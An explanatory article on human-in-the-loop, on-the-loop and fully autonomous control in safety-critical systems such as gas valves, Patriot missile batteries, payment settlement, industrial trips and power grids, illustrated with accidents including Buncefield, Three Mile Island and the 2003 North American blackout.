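# Human Supervision and Full Autonomy in Safety-Critical Automation: Industrial Control, Missile Defence and Interbank Settlement

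## What automation, supervision and autonomy mean

Safety-critical automation is the use of machines to run processes whose failure can kill people or do serious economic damage. Automation means a machine carrying out a task that a person would otherwise do, by any method, whether a spring-loaded valve or a neural network. Power grids, chemical plants, air-defence batteries and central-bank payment systems have depended on such automation for decades. Most of these systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance, and most have human operators watching. These are separate safeguards, and a system can have one without the other. The word "autonomous" blurs the distinction because people use it for a machine that lacks either one.

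### A valve, a missile battery and a payment queue

A slam-shut valve protects the low-pressure pipes that carry gas to houses from excess pressure. US federal law requires pipeline operators to fit some kind of pressure-relieving or pressure-limiting device wherever a failure could push a line past its maximum allowable pressure (*Protection against accidental overpressuring*, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). When the pressure passes a setpoint, a mechanism in the slam-shut valve unlatches and a flapper closes across the pipe, stopping the gas (Baker Hughes, *Ultra Low Pressure Slam Shut Protection*, 2019). The valve detects only whether the pressure has crossed a limit that people chose beforehand. Nobody can step in while the flapper closes, and the valve then stays shut until a technician resets it by hand.

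Electronic versions require engineers to decide more in advance. *HIPPS Safety Logic Implementation*, software documentation from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes a typical arrangement in which three sensors measure the pressure. The valve shuts only when at least two of them detect that the pressure has reached the trip point, which is 90 to 95 per cent of the maximum allowable pressure. Maintenance staff may bypass no more than one sensor.

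Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system. In both wars against Iraq, its crews used it against ballistic missiles in what *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) calls a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". In this mode, the computer classifies each object on the radar, picks targets and launches missiles. Engineers wrote the classification rules years earlier, and the crew chose to switch the battery to automatic. An operator can still stop an engagement, but has only seconds to do so.

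Banks settle large payments with each other through accounts at the central bank. Suppose one bank owes another 100 million euros but has only 20 million in its account, so its payment waits in a queue. The second bank then submits a payment of 90 million in the other direction. An algorithm finds the pair and settles both at once, so the first bank's balance falls by only 10 million. The algorithm selects which waiting payments settle together, but the central bank wrote the matching rules, and staff at the banks set priorities and limits. Until the match, the paying bank can withdraw its payment and the central bank's operators can halt the whole system, but nobody can undo the payment after it settles.

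### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

All three are fixed-rule systems, meaning that their designers or operators specified the responses to each input before the system ran. They differ in what a person can do once the system is running.

A system has a human in the loop if the machine does not act until a person approves. It has a human on the loop if the machine acts unless a person stops it, which engineers also call supervisory control. A system is fully autonomous if it performs the whole function and no person approves its actions or can step in. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, stress that these terms describe a machine's relationship to its controller, not its intelligence. By their account, a toaster and a landmine both operate with the human out of the loop once someone has activated them.

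Their Washington think tank, CNAS, gave diplomats similar definitions in its *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), but usage has never been uniform. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, count a person who can start or stop the automation as in the loop, and reserve "on the loop" for someone who controls only the planning. The Patriot operator who can stop the system is therefore on the loop by CNAS's definitions but in the loop by Cowen and Williams's. An official who promises to keep a human in the loop could therefore mean that a person must approve every launch, or only that a person could prevent one. Cowen and Williams also use the older terms "management by consent" and "management by exception", which are harder to misread.

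### Ten levels

The best-known attempt to grade these arrangements more finely is in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines with sensors and mechanical arms. They thought a fully autonomous undersea robot was beyond the technology of the day and wanted to describe the options short of it. Their table ran to three pages, and later authors shortened it to ten lines. The table here uses the shorter version and adds the corresponding "loop" terms in the right-hand column.

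| Level | What the computer does | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
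| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop for that step |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop for that step |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Out of the loop for that step |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop for that step |

Patriot is at level 6 in automatic mode and level 5 in semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must order the launch. The payment queue is at level 7. A bank can withdraw a payment while it waits, but nobody sees a particular match before it settles, and the banks learn of it from a confirmation. A purely mechanical slam-shut valve is at level 10, but adding an alarm moves it to level 7, even though the valve works exactly as before.

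That last oddity points to a weakness in the scale. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, recall that Sheridan and Verplank drew up their table for "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. A computer's influence also does not rise steadily with its level. A computer at level 3 that chooses the few options a person sees may affect the outcome more than its rank suggests. A machine at level 6 is semi-autonomous by its number, fully autonomous if the word means able to do the work without help, and not autonomous if it means free from direction.

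Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". Scharre and Horowitz report that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned levels of autonomy in 2012. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept that such models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. The scale is still useful for labelling individual decisions, but a single number for a whole power station or air-defence battery means very little.

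### Four stages

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens partly solved this problem by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slam-shut valve | A sensing line carries the pressure to the valve | The mechanism compares it with the setpoint | Level 10 | The flapper closes; a person reopens it |
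| Patriot, automatic mode | Radar tracks objects | The computer classifies each track | Level 6 | The battery launches unless the operator stops it |
| Payment queue | Banks submit payments | The algorithm searches for payments that offset one another | Level 7 | The system moves money between accounts |

The machine does the analysis in every row, even where a person holds a veto. A Patriot operator decides whether to veto a launch largely from the computer's classification of the target, so if the classification is wrong, the operator's decision is based on the same mistake. Hawley and colleagues trace Patriot's attacks on friendly forces to misclassified tracks.

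The stages also help explain an accident in which people watched a failure unfold but could not stop it remotely. On 13 September 2018, a work crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, took an old cast-iron gas main out of service. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, found that a nearby regulator station's pressure-sensing lines were still attached to that main. As pressure in the main fell, the station's regulators opened further, as designed, until they were fully open. Gas from a supply at about 75 pounds per square inch flowed into pipes meant for about half a pound per square inch.

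The regulators had carried out all four stages by themselves. The gas company's controllers in Columbus, Ohio, had a SCADA system, software that normally collects readings from remote equipment and lets operators send commands to it. Theirs could not send commands. It raised high-pressure alarms at 4:04 and 4:05 p.m., and the controller telephoned a technician at 4:06. Around 4:30 a technician at the station heard the gas rushing through, turned the regulators down and isolated them. By then houses were burning in three towns. The controllers were not on the loop, even if an organisation chart would have shown them supervising the network, because they could monitor the regulators but not stop them.

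### Two separate questions

How closely people supervise a machine is separate from how fully they specified its behaviour in advance. Scharre and Horowitz show the difference with thermostats. A mechanical thermostat responds to temperature in one simple way, and a programmable one follows more elaborate rules. A learning thermostat, such as Google's Nest, adjusts itself to the household, and nobody can predict its behaviour directly by reading its code. Less of the behaviour can be known in advance with each type, but the level of supervision is the same, because nobody supervises any of them while the owner is out.

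By contrast, when a Patriot crew switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode, the classification rules stay the same, but the operator's role shrinks from approving launches to vetoing them.

| | A person supervises closely | No person supervises |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rules** | Patriot in automatic mode: an operator watches and can stop a launch | Airbag: it inflates when sensors register a crash, and nobody can intervene |
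| **Learned behaviour** | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised): neural networks steer, and the driver must watch and can take over | Nest thermostat in an empty house |

A single car can contain examples from two of the four cells: an airbag and a steering network. The airbag has less supervision, but few people object to it because its one action is simple and engineers have tested it exhaustively. The driver watches the steering because nobody can list in advance everything the network will do. In these cases, supervision and tight specification each make up for the lack of the other. Systems in the bottom right-hand cell have neither, which is tolerable for a thermostat only because little can go wrong.

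The grid leaves out the task, which Scharre and Horowitz treat as a third dimension. SIPRI's *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems* also presents autonomy as three-dimensional. A toaster and a landmine belong in the same cell as the airbag because both have simple mechanisms and no supervisor, even though the landmine kills people.

Learning is also different from open-ended autonomy, which is a machine's freedom to choose its own steps towards a goal, including steps nobody listed in advance. The Nest learns its schedule, but it can only turn heating and cooling up or down. A software agent asked to repair a program may read files, write code and install tools in whatever order it works out. Its designers have not fixed which actions are possible or which of them it will take.

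### Why designers automate

Hawley and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Christopher Wickens, give three motives for automation: to do what people cannot do, to do what people do badly or only under a heavy workload, and to help people with the rest. In safety-critical systems, the first motive often applies because people are too slow. An airbag, for example, has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can engage targets on their own under human supervision, built for attacks that leave a person too little time to respond. Distance can also make automation necessary. Sheridan came to supervisory control through space flight, where a signal may take minutes or hours to arrive. Controllers on the ground cannot steer in real time, so the spacecraft has to do some of the controlling itself.

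Volume is a separate reason to automate. Patriot's built-in decision logic lets a crew handle more threats at once than it could by hand. Large payment systems settle hundreds of thousands of payments a day, and no clerk could search a long queue for combinations of payments that offset one another.

The psychologist Paul Fitts listed in 1951 what people and machines each do better. Hawley and colleagues sum up the lesson of his list as people being flexible but inconsistent, and machines consistent but inflexible. Lawrence suffered from the machines' inflexibility. The regulator station had two regulators in series, the second as a backup, but both took their readings from the dead main, so both opened. After the disaster, the gas company's owner, NiSource, promised $150 million for devices that "slam shut" gas lines at risky pressures, as Lincoln Daily News reported in *NiSource lapses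 led to deadly Massachusetts blast*. These devices, which were part of NiSource's response, also follow a fixed rule without a supervisor.

Designers also automate to keep staff out of danger. Sheridan and Verplank studied undersea machines at a time when divers were dying from work at the limits of what the body can stand.

None of these reasons determines which tasks a designer should leave for the operator. The simplest policy is to automate whatever a machine can do. It is associated with Alphonse Chapanis, a founder of human-factors engineering, and Hawley and colleagues paraphrase it as "Let the machine do it". People are then left with the tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate, whether or not those tasks make a sensible job together. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of work with "very high levels of responsibility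 and very little to do". Patriot operators in automatic mode have this kind of job. They watch a screen for hours and then have a few seconds to veto a launch.

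## Industrial plants: controllers, safety trips and operators

Control-room operators in refineries and chemical plants have a job much like the Patriot operator's, but they usually have minutes to act rather than seconds. Small computers hold levels, pressures and temperatures steady while the operator watches. Separate equipment shuts the process down, without needing approval, when a reading crosses a limit. A single tank can therefore have both supervised and unsupervised automation, each following fixed rules.

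### From the tank to the screen

A tank in an industrial plant might receive liquid through a valve and feed it to the next stage of a process. A sensor measures the level and sends it down a pair of wires as an electric current, by convention between 4 and 20 milliamps. An empty tank gives 4 milliamps, a full one gives 20, and one 60 per cent full gives 13.6. The scale starts at 4 so that a broken wire, which carries no current, looks different from an empty tank. But a sensor stuck at 60 per cent still sends a normal 13.6 milliamps, so the signal alone cannot reveal the fault.

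A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that repeats one cycle many times a second. It reads every input into memory, runs its program on those stored values, and writes the results to the valves, pumps and switches. If an input changes while the program is running, the PLC reads the new value on the next cycle. If a cycle takes too long, a watchdog timer halts the PLC, and the outputs go to a state the engineers chose beforehand.

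The program for the tank is a feedback loop. Someone chooses a setpoint, which is the target value, say 60 per cent. On each cycle the PLC subtracts the measured level from the setpoint and moves the inlet valve in proportion to the error. If it moves the valve two points for each point of error, a level 3 points too high closes the valve by 6 points. This simple rule has a weakness. Suppose the next stage starts to draw more liquid, and the valve has to stay 10 points wider open to keep up. The rule holds it there only while the level is 5 points too low. Most controllers therefore add a term that grows for as long as the error lasts, and some add another for how fast the error is changing:

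valve adjustment = A × e + B × ∫e dt + C × de/dt

Here e is the error, and engineers tune the constants A, B and C to suit the tank.

The PLC also sends the reading to the site's SCADA system, which shows the tank on a screen. The operator can change the setpoint there, or switch the loop to manual and position the valve directly. In automatic mode the operator is on the loop, because the PLC keeps adjusting the valve whether or not anyone is watching.

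Engineers describe the chain with the Purdue model, which sorts a company's equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process.

| Purdue level | Equipment | What becomes of the tank reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | A current of 13.6 milliamps |
| 1 | PLCs | "60 per cent", which the PLC compares with the setpoint |
| 2 | SCADA screens and alarms | A picture of the tank in front of the operator |
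| 3 | Site-wide records and scheduling | A point on a week-long trend |
| 4 and above | Business computers | A stock figure for ordering and billing |

Security staff use the levels to decide where to put barriers, and many add a buffer zone, level 3.5, between the plant and the office network. Their monitoring is less complete closer to the machinery. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 20 per cent had full coverage from their threat-detection tools at level 3 but only 10 per cent at level 2. Newer connections cut across the levels. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of the AI tools in live use at plants can write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through the cloud.

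### Alarms, and why the trip is separate

An alarm comes between ordinary control and a shutdown. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an alarm as a call for timely action by a person, and advises plants to log events that do not need an operator's attention rather than sound an alarm for them. The alarm setting must leave the operator time to respond. If the level can rise by one percentage point a minute, an alarm at 85 per cent gives the operator ten minutes before a trip at 95.

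The trip belongs to a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensor, logic and valve and is used only to put the plant into a safe state. The PLC already measures the level and controls a valve, but if the trip shared that equipment, one fault could both cause an overflow and disable the protection against it. If a shared gauge stuck at 58 per cent, for example, the PLC would open the inlet valve to bring the level up to 60, then open it further when the reading did not change. The tank would overflow, and the trip would not act because its reading would also be 58. The backup regulator at Lawrence failed in much the same way.

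A second gauge is not enough. HSE asks designers to consider everything the control and protection systems share, including power supplies, wiring routes, software, maintenance procedures and the people who carry them out. It suggests using different technology for different protective systems, so that one design error cannot disable them all. Trips should also stay tripped until a person resets them, unless there is a good reason otherwise. Protective relays on power grids are separate from ordinary control for similar reasons. Separation also lets a company retune its controller, or even replace it with one that learns, without changing the trip.

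### How often a trip fails

A trip may sit idle for years, so a fault can disable it unnoticed until it has to act. Engineers rate it by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does nothing when the level reaches the limit. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. The bands below apply to systems that have to act no more than about once a year.

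| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Fails about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

For a single channel, meaning one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, the calculation is short. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures, which are faults that stop the trip from working and give no sign. Let T be the time between proof tests, when technicians check the whole trip and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the probability that the trip is dead is close to zero. After t hours it is about λt, provided that number is small, and just before the next test it has reached λT. A demand could come at any time in between, so the average is half the final value:

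average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 57 years, and the plant tests the trip every year, or 8,760 hours, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088. The trip fails roughly once in 114 demands, which puts it near the weak end of level 2. If the plant tests it every two years instead, the figure doubles to 0.0175 and the same hardware falls to level 1.

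A second channel ought to help enormously if either channel can stop the flow. With fully independent failures, the average would be (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is 86 times better. (The divisor is 3, where squaring the single-channel result would give 4, because both channels are most likely to be dead at the same time, late in the interval between tests.) In practice some faults disable both channels together. One technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly, or the same deposit may block both. Engineers call these common-cause failures and assign them a share, β, of the failure rate. With β at 10 per cent:

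[(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.00008 + 0.00088 ≈ 0.001

The second channel now improves the trip by a factor of 9 instead of 86. Common causes account for over nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so a third identical channel would reduce it very little. The unrounded result of 0.00096 is just inside level 3, but the 10 per cent is itself an estimate, so the margin is too thin to rely on.

### The operator as one layer among several

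Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to decide how reliable a trip needs to be. They estimate how often something will go wrong, multiply by the probability that each independent safeguard fails, and compare the result with the accident frequency the company will tolerate. The risk reduction still required can then be expressed as a probability of failure on demand for the safety instrumented system (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*).

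This calculation counts the operator as a component with a failure rate. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant may be able to claim 0.01, but no lower. Suppose a tank's level control fails once in ten years and the company will accept one overflow in 10,000 years.

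| Safeguards | Overflows per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and single-channel trip | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0088 | About 11,000 years |
| Single-channel trip only | 0.1 × 0.0088 | About 1,100 years |
| Two-channel trip only | 0.1 × 0.00096 | About 10,000 years |

On these numbers, a competent operator reduces risk about as much as a second channel, but only if the alarm is independent of the original fault. If the level control failed because its gauge stuck, an alarm on that gauge will never sound, and the operator's probability of failure rises from 0.1 to 1. Under HSE's guidance, a plant that claims a probability lower than 0.1 must also treat the alarm system and the operator together as a safety-related system and design it to safety integrity level 1 or 2.

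### Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, overflowed on 11 December 2005 despite having a gauge, three alarms and an independent trip. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) sets out the causes its investigation found. HSE and the Environment Agency act jointly as the Authority to enforce the COMAH rules on major hazards.

Petrol began flowing into the tank at 6:50 on Saturday evening. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the level shown on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. All three alarms relied on that gauge, so none could sound. A separate switch higher up should have closed the pipeline valves automatically, but it didn't work. At 5:37 petrol started to spill from vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted staff. Someone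 pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door was fairly quiet at that hour on a Sunday.

The switch at Buncefield failed because it had no padlock. Technicians tested it by moving a lever, which then needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the installers apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. Each periodic test could therefore leave the switch disabled, so more frequent testing would not have helped. The formula λT/2 applies only if a test leaves the trip in working order.

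The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, a rate of about 50 a year. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Most of these faults did not threaten an overflow, but a safety case that assumed one control failure in ten years would have been worthless here. As the Competent Authority points out, each device's faults made the site more dependent on the other device, and management never examined the two together.

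The supervisors nominally had two and a half hours to notice the problem, but they filled tanks by waiting for alarms, and each of the eight used the alarm levels differently. Their screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack with four others. They had no direct reading of the flow in the pipeline and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The red emergency stop button on the screen was not connected to anything. To stop the pipeline, staff had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

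The installed gauging software lacked an alarm, available in later versions, that might have made a difference. It could alert operators when the measured level did not match the filling data, for example when the level stayed flat while fuel was flowing in. This is still a fixed rule, but it checks whether the gauge reading is believable. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance that followed the accident, has one appendix on layer-of-protection analysis for overflowing tanks and another on automatic overfill protection.

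### Three Mile Island

A common design rule for nuclear reactors requires automatic systems to keep the reactor safe without human action for a set period after a fault, typically 10 to 30 minutes depending on the country and the fault. Operators understand the situation least in those first minutes, when many alarms go off at once and some instruments may be wrong. The rule still allows operators to intervene during this period.

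On 28 March 1979, the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania started automatically, but the operators turned most of it off. The Kemeny Commission's official *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) traced the damage to that decision and to what had misled the operators.

The trouble began at the pressurizer, a vessel that regulates the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. Its relief valve opened correctly when the pressure rose but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

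They were also watching a level, in the pressurizer, which they had been trained to keep from filling completely because a pocket of steam at the top cushions changes in pressure. The level was rising, which would normally mean that the reactor had plenty of water, but with the relief valve above it open, the pressurizer could fill while the reactor ran short. Unlike the gauge at Buncefield, this one was probably accurate, but it measured the water in the pressurizer, and the operators used it to judge the water in the reactor. They cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Falling pressure should have warned them that the reactor was losing water, but more than 100 alarms had gone off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind.

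The Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not interfered with the cooling, even with the valve stuck open. Instead, the fuel overheated severely, although the plant's other barriers held back almost all of the radioactive iodine.

The Kemeny Commission found that training and procedures had left the operators at Three Mile Island unprepared, and that others had seen the danger beforehand. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling after seeing the pressurizer level rise. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could uncover the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the nuclear regulator told other plants what operators should do. Locking the operators out of the pumps would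 have prevented the accident, but it would leave them unable to intervene when the automatic system was at fault. A less drastic remedy is to let them cut the cooling only after checking specified conditions, such as pressure as well as level.

### Running a plant by hand

Keeping a plant running without its central control system is harder than stopping it with a safety trip. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) reports that by early August 2026 intruders had reached internet-connected PLCs at water systems in at least seven US states, and that operators lost monitoring or control. Staff in that position may have to read a gauge at the tank, radio the figure to a colleague and turn a valve by hand.

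In the ninth annual State of ICS/OT Security survey, which SANS (2026) presented in November, only 15 per cent of practitioners believed that their critical processes could maintain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours (ICS stands for industrial control systems). According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), SANS surveyed 696 practitioners about running without centralised control. Another 34 per cent described themselves as partially capable, and 40 per cent did not know. Because so many were unsure and SANS collected opinions instead of timing plants in operation, the result does not show that 85 per cent of plants would fail within two days. The question also covered only the loss of central control, so the answers are little guide to how a plant would manage if its PLCs and trips failed too.

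Security chiefs sounded far more confident. In a smaller companion sample, 38 per cent expected to run indefinitely on control systems cut off from the office network, 62 per cent expected to get by temporarily on manual controls, and none expected a halt. The gap is partly due to differences in the questions, since SANS asked the chiefs about a failure of office IT and did not specify a 48-hour threshold. But only 14 per cent of the chiefs reported routine technical validation of their defences, and only 58 per cent said that their exercises had to include plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to operate the plant manually.

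Earlier surveys also suggest that organisations plan more than they practise. In 2023, 56 per cent of organisations told SANS that they had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual running during a cyber incident, which is a much easier test than 48 hours of safe production. Two years later, Christopher found that only a third tested or simulated recovery of their industrial systems, and 16 per cent said they never formally tested their resilience plans. Knowledge of how to run the plant may also be limited to a few people. In the 2026 survey, 68 per cent said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

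## Electricity grids: automatic protection and control-room decisions

A power grid has very little buffer between supply and demand, unlike a tank, where liquid can build up while controllers correct an error. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. A short circuit can wreck equipment in under a second, while a power station may take hours to start. Engineers have therefore divided grid control by speed, and people make only the slower decisions.

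| Time available | What acts | Who sets the rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Protective relays disconnect a faulty line or generator | Engineers at the company that owns the equipment | Nobody during the trip; operators can reconnect the equipment later |
| Fractions of a second | Load-shedding relays cut off customers when frequency falls too far | Regional planners | Nobody during the trip; operators restore supply later |
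| Seconds | Governors adjust the output of individual generators | Plant owners, within the grid's connection rules | Power-station staff |
| Every few seconds | Automatic generation control sends new targets to power stations | The grid operator, using a standard formula | Control-room operators, who can suspend it |
| Minutes to hours | Operators start power stations, switch lines or order power cuts | The grid operator's own procedures | The operators themselves |

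### Relays and governors

One common type of relay divides the voltage on a line by the current. In a simplified example, 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps give 200 ohms. A short circuit might lower the voltage to 40,000 volts and raise the current to 8,000 amps, which gives 5 ohms. A relay set to trip below 60 ohms would then open a circuit breaker and isolate the line. Many relays also have a longer-range setting, called zone 3, which covers faults on the lines beyond their own. For these faults, the relay waits about a second before tripping so that the relay nearer the fault can act first.

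A relay that divides voltage by current can trip when there is no short circuit. If a healthy line is carrying 3,000 amps and its voltage sags to 174,000 volts, the result is 58 ohms, which is low enough to trip the relay.

Governors deal with smaller disturbances. As a generator slows, its governor admits more steam or water. Governors are commonly set to use the machine's full capacity if frequency falls by 5 per cent, or 3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid, so a fall of 0.02 hertz adds about 3 megawatts (MW) from a 500 MW unit. In continental Europe this response must start within two seconds and may take up to 30 to deploy fully, according to the German university FAU (2025). Governors stop the frequency falling further but do not bring it back to normal.

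### The area control error

That job belongs to automatic generation control. Large grids consist of areas that trade power with one another on a schedule, and each area has an operator responsible for balancing its supply and demand. The operator's computer calculates how far the area has strayed from its obligations, then tells power stations to raise or lower their output. NERC's *White Paper on the Calculation of Reporting ACE* (2015) gives the formula used in North America, where NERC writes the reliability standards. Leaving out a correction for meter error, which is normally zero, the area control error (ACE) is:

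ACE = (actual − scheduled interchange) − 10B(actual − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the net power flowing out of the area, in megawatts. B, the frequency bias setting, is how much more or less power the area should supply when frequency changes, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. It is negative because the area should supply more power when frequency falls. The 10 converts B to megawatts per hertz.

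Suppose an area is exporting 100 MW less than scheduled, B is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the frequency is 59.98 Hz when it should be 60:

ACE = −100 − (10 × −50 × −0.02) = −100 − 10 = −110 MW

The area is 110 MW short. It owes its neighbours 100 MW, plus 10 MW towards restoring the shared frequency.

The frequency term also stops automatic generation control from reversing the governors' response. If a power station fails in another area and the frequency drops to 59.98 Hz, governors in this area might raise output by 10 MW. Interchange is then 10 MW above schedule, the frequency term subtracts 10 MW, and ACE is zero. Without that term, ACE would be 10 MW and the computer would cut the extra output.

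NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* requires operators to collect the data for this calculation at least every six seconds. Operators are on the loop and have some discretion over the method. An older standard, NERC's *Frequency Response and Bias* (2008), required them to run automatic generation control on this formula unless doing so would harm reliability.

### Cutting off customers by rule

If a large power station fails, governors may not make up the loss quickly enough. Relays then disconnect blocks of customers as the grid's frequency falls to preset levels. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* describes this as a last resort. In the south-eastern United States, the regional reliability body SERC requires planners to choose the share of demand to cut, the frequencies and the time delays. In the north-east, NPCC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2012) requires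 larger utilities to cut about 7 per cent of their demand at each of four frequencies: 59.5, 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 hertz.

These cuts happen without an operator's approval because there is no time to ask for it. *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026) reports that the frequency fell at more than 1.5 hertz a second during that blackout. At that rate, it would pass all four north-eastern thresholds in 0.4 seconds. Delay also makes the shortage worse, since generators disconnect at very low frequencies to protect their turbines. People decide who loses power long beforehand, when they assign circuits to each stage.

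Operators can also order power cuts before the frequency falls. In August 2003, operators in an Ohio control room needed to do this but did not know it.

### August 2003: an hour without alarms

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost its control-room alarms at 14:14 on 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the alarm program stalled while processing one event, as new data piled up behind it. The operators got no warning that it had stopped. When the server running the program failed at 14:41, a backup took over automatically, but it inherited the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The failures twice disabled automatic generation control and slowed the operators' screens, which could take 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three.

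Computer staff received an automatic page and restarted the servers. They thought they had solved the problem by 15:08, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

Meanwhile FirstEnergy was losing its main lines into the Cleveland area. A heavily loaded line heats up and sags, and the utility had let trees grow too tall beneath its lines. Three 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and tripped, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was at only 44 per cent. The relays correctly disconnected the lines, because a line touching a tree is a short circuit. But each trip pushed more current onto the remaining lines, and the operators received no alarm for any of the three trips.

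FirstEnergy's operators did receive telephone calls, including one at 14:32 from a neighbouring utility about a line that had tripped and reconnected. They had no alarm to match the report, and took the lack of one as evidence that their system was fine. A dispatcher finally told the computer staff at about 15:42 that something was seriously wrong. The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but its software for estimating the state of the grid was effectively out of use for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had corrected a data error and forgotten to switch the automatic runs back on.

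Like the supervisors at Buncefield, FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms that could not sound. They were worse off in one respect, because a single software failure silenced the alarms for their entire network. Formally, they were supervising the grid and had the authority to act. The Task Force concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout, but only if the operators had done so before the next major line failed.

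That line, Sammis–Star, tripped at 16:05:57, although it had not touched a tree and had no fault. Current was high and voltage low, so the ratio of voltage to current fell within the relay's zone 3 setting and the relay disconnected the line. Its power shifted to other lines, where more relays reacted to overload as if it were a short circuit. Surges then swept through Michigan, Ontario and New York, and generators disconnected to protect themselves.

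By 16:13, about seven minutes after the Sammis–Star line tripped, more than 500 generating units had shut down. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The alarm software was one of several causes. The Task Force also faulted FirstEnergy for failing to keep trees clear of its lines and for not understanding how weak its system had become. Better alarms would have shown the operators which lines were out, but the operators would still have had to recognise that the only remedy left was to black out part of Cleveland.

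### April 2025: too much voltage

The Iberian blackout began with high voltage, which frequency-based load shedding does not address. Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Motors generally absorb it. Transmission lines absorb it when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when demand is low.

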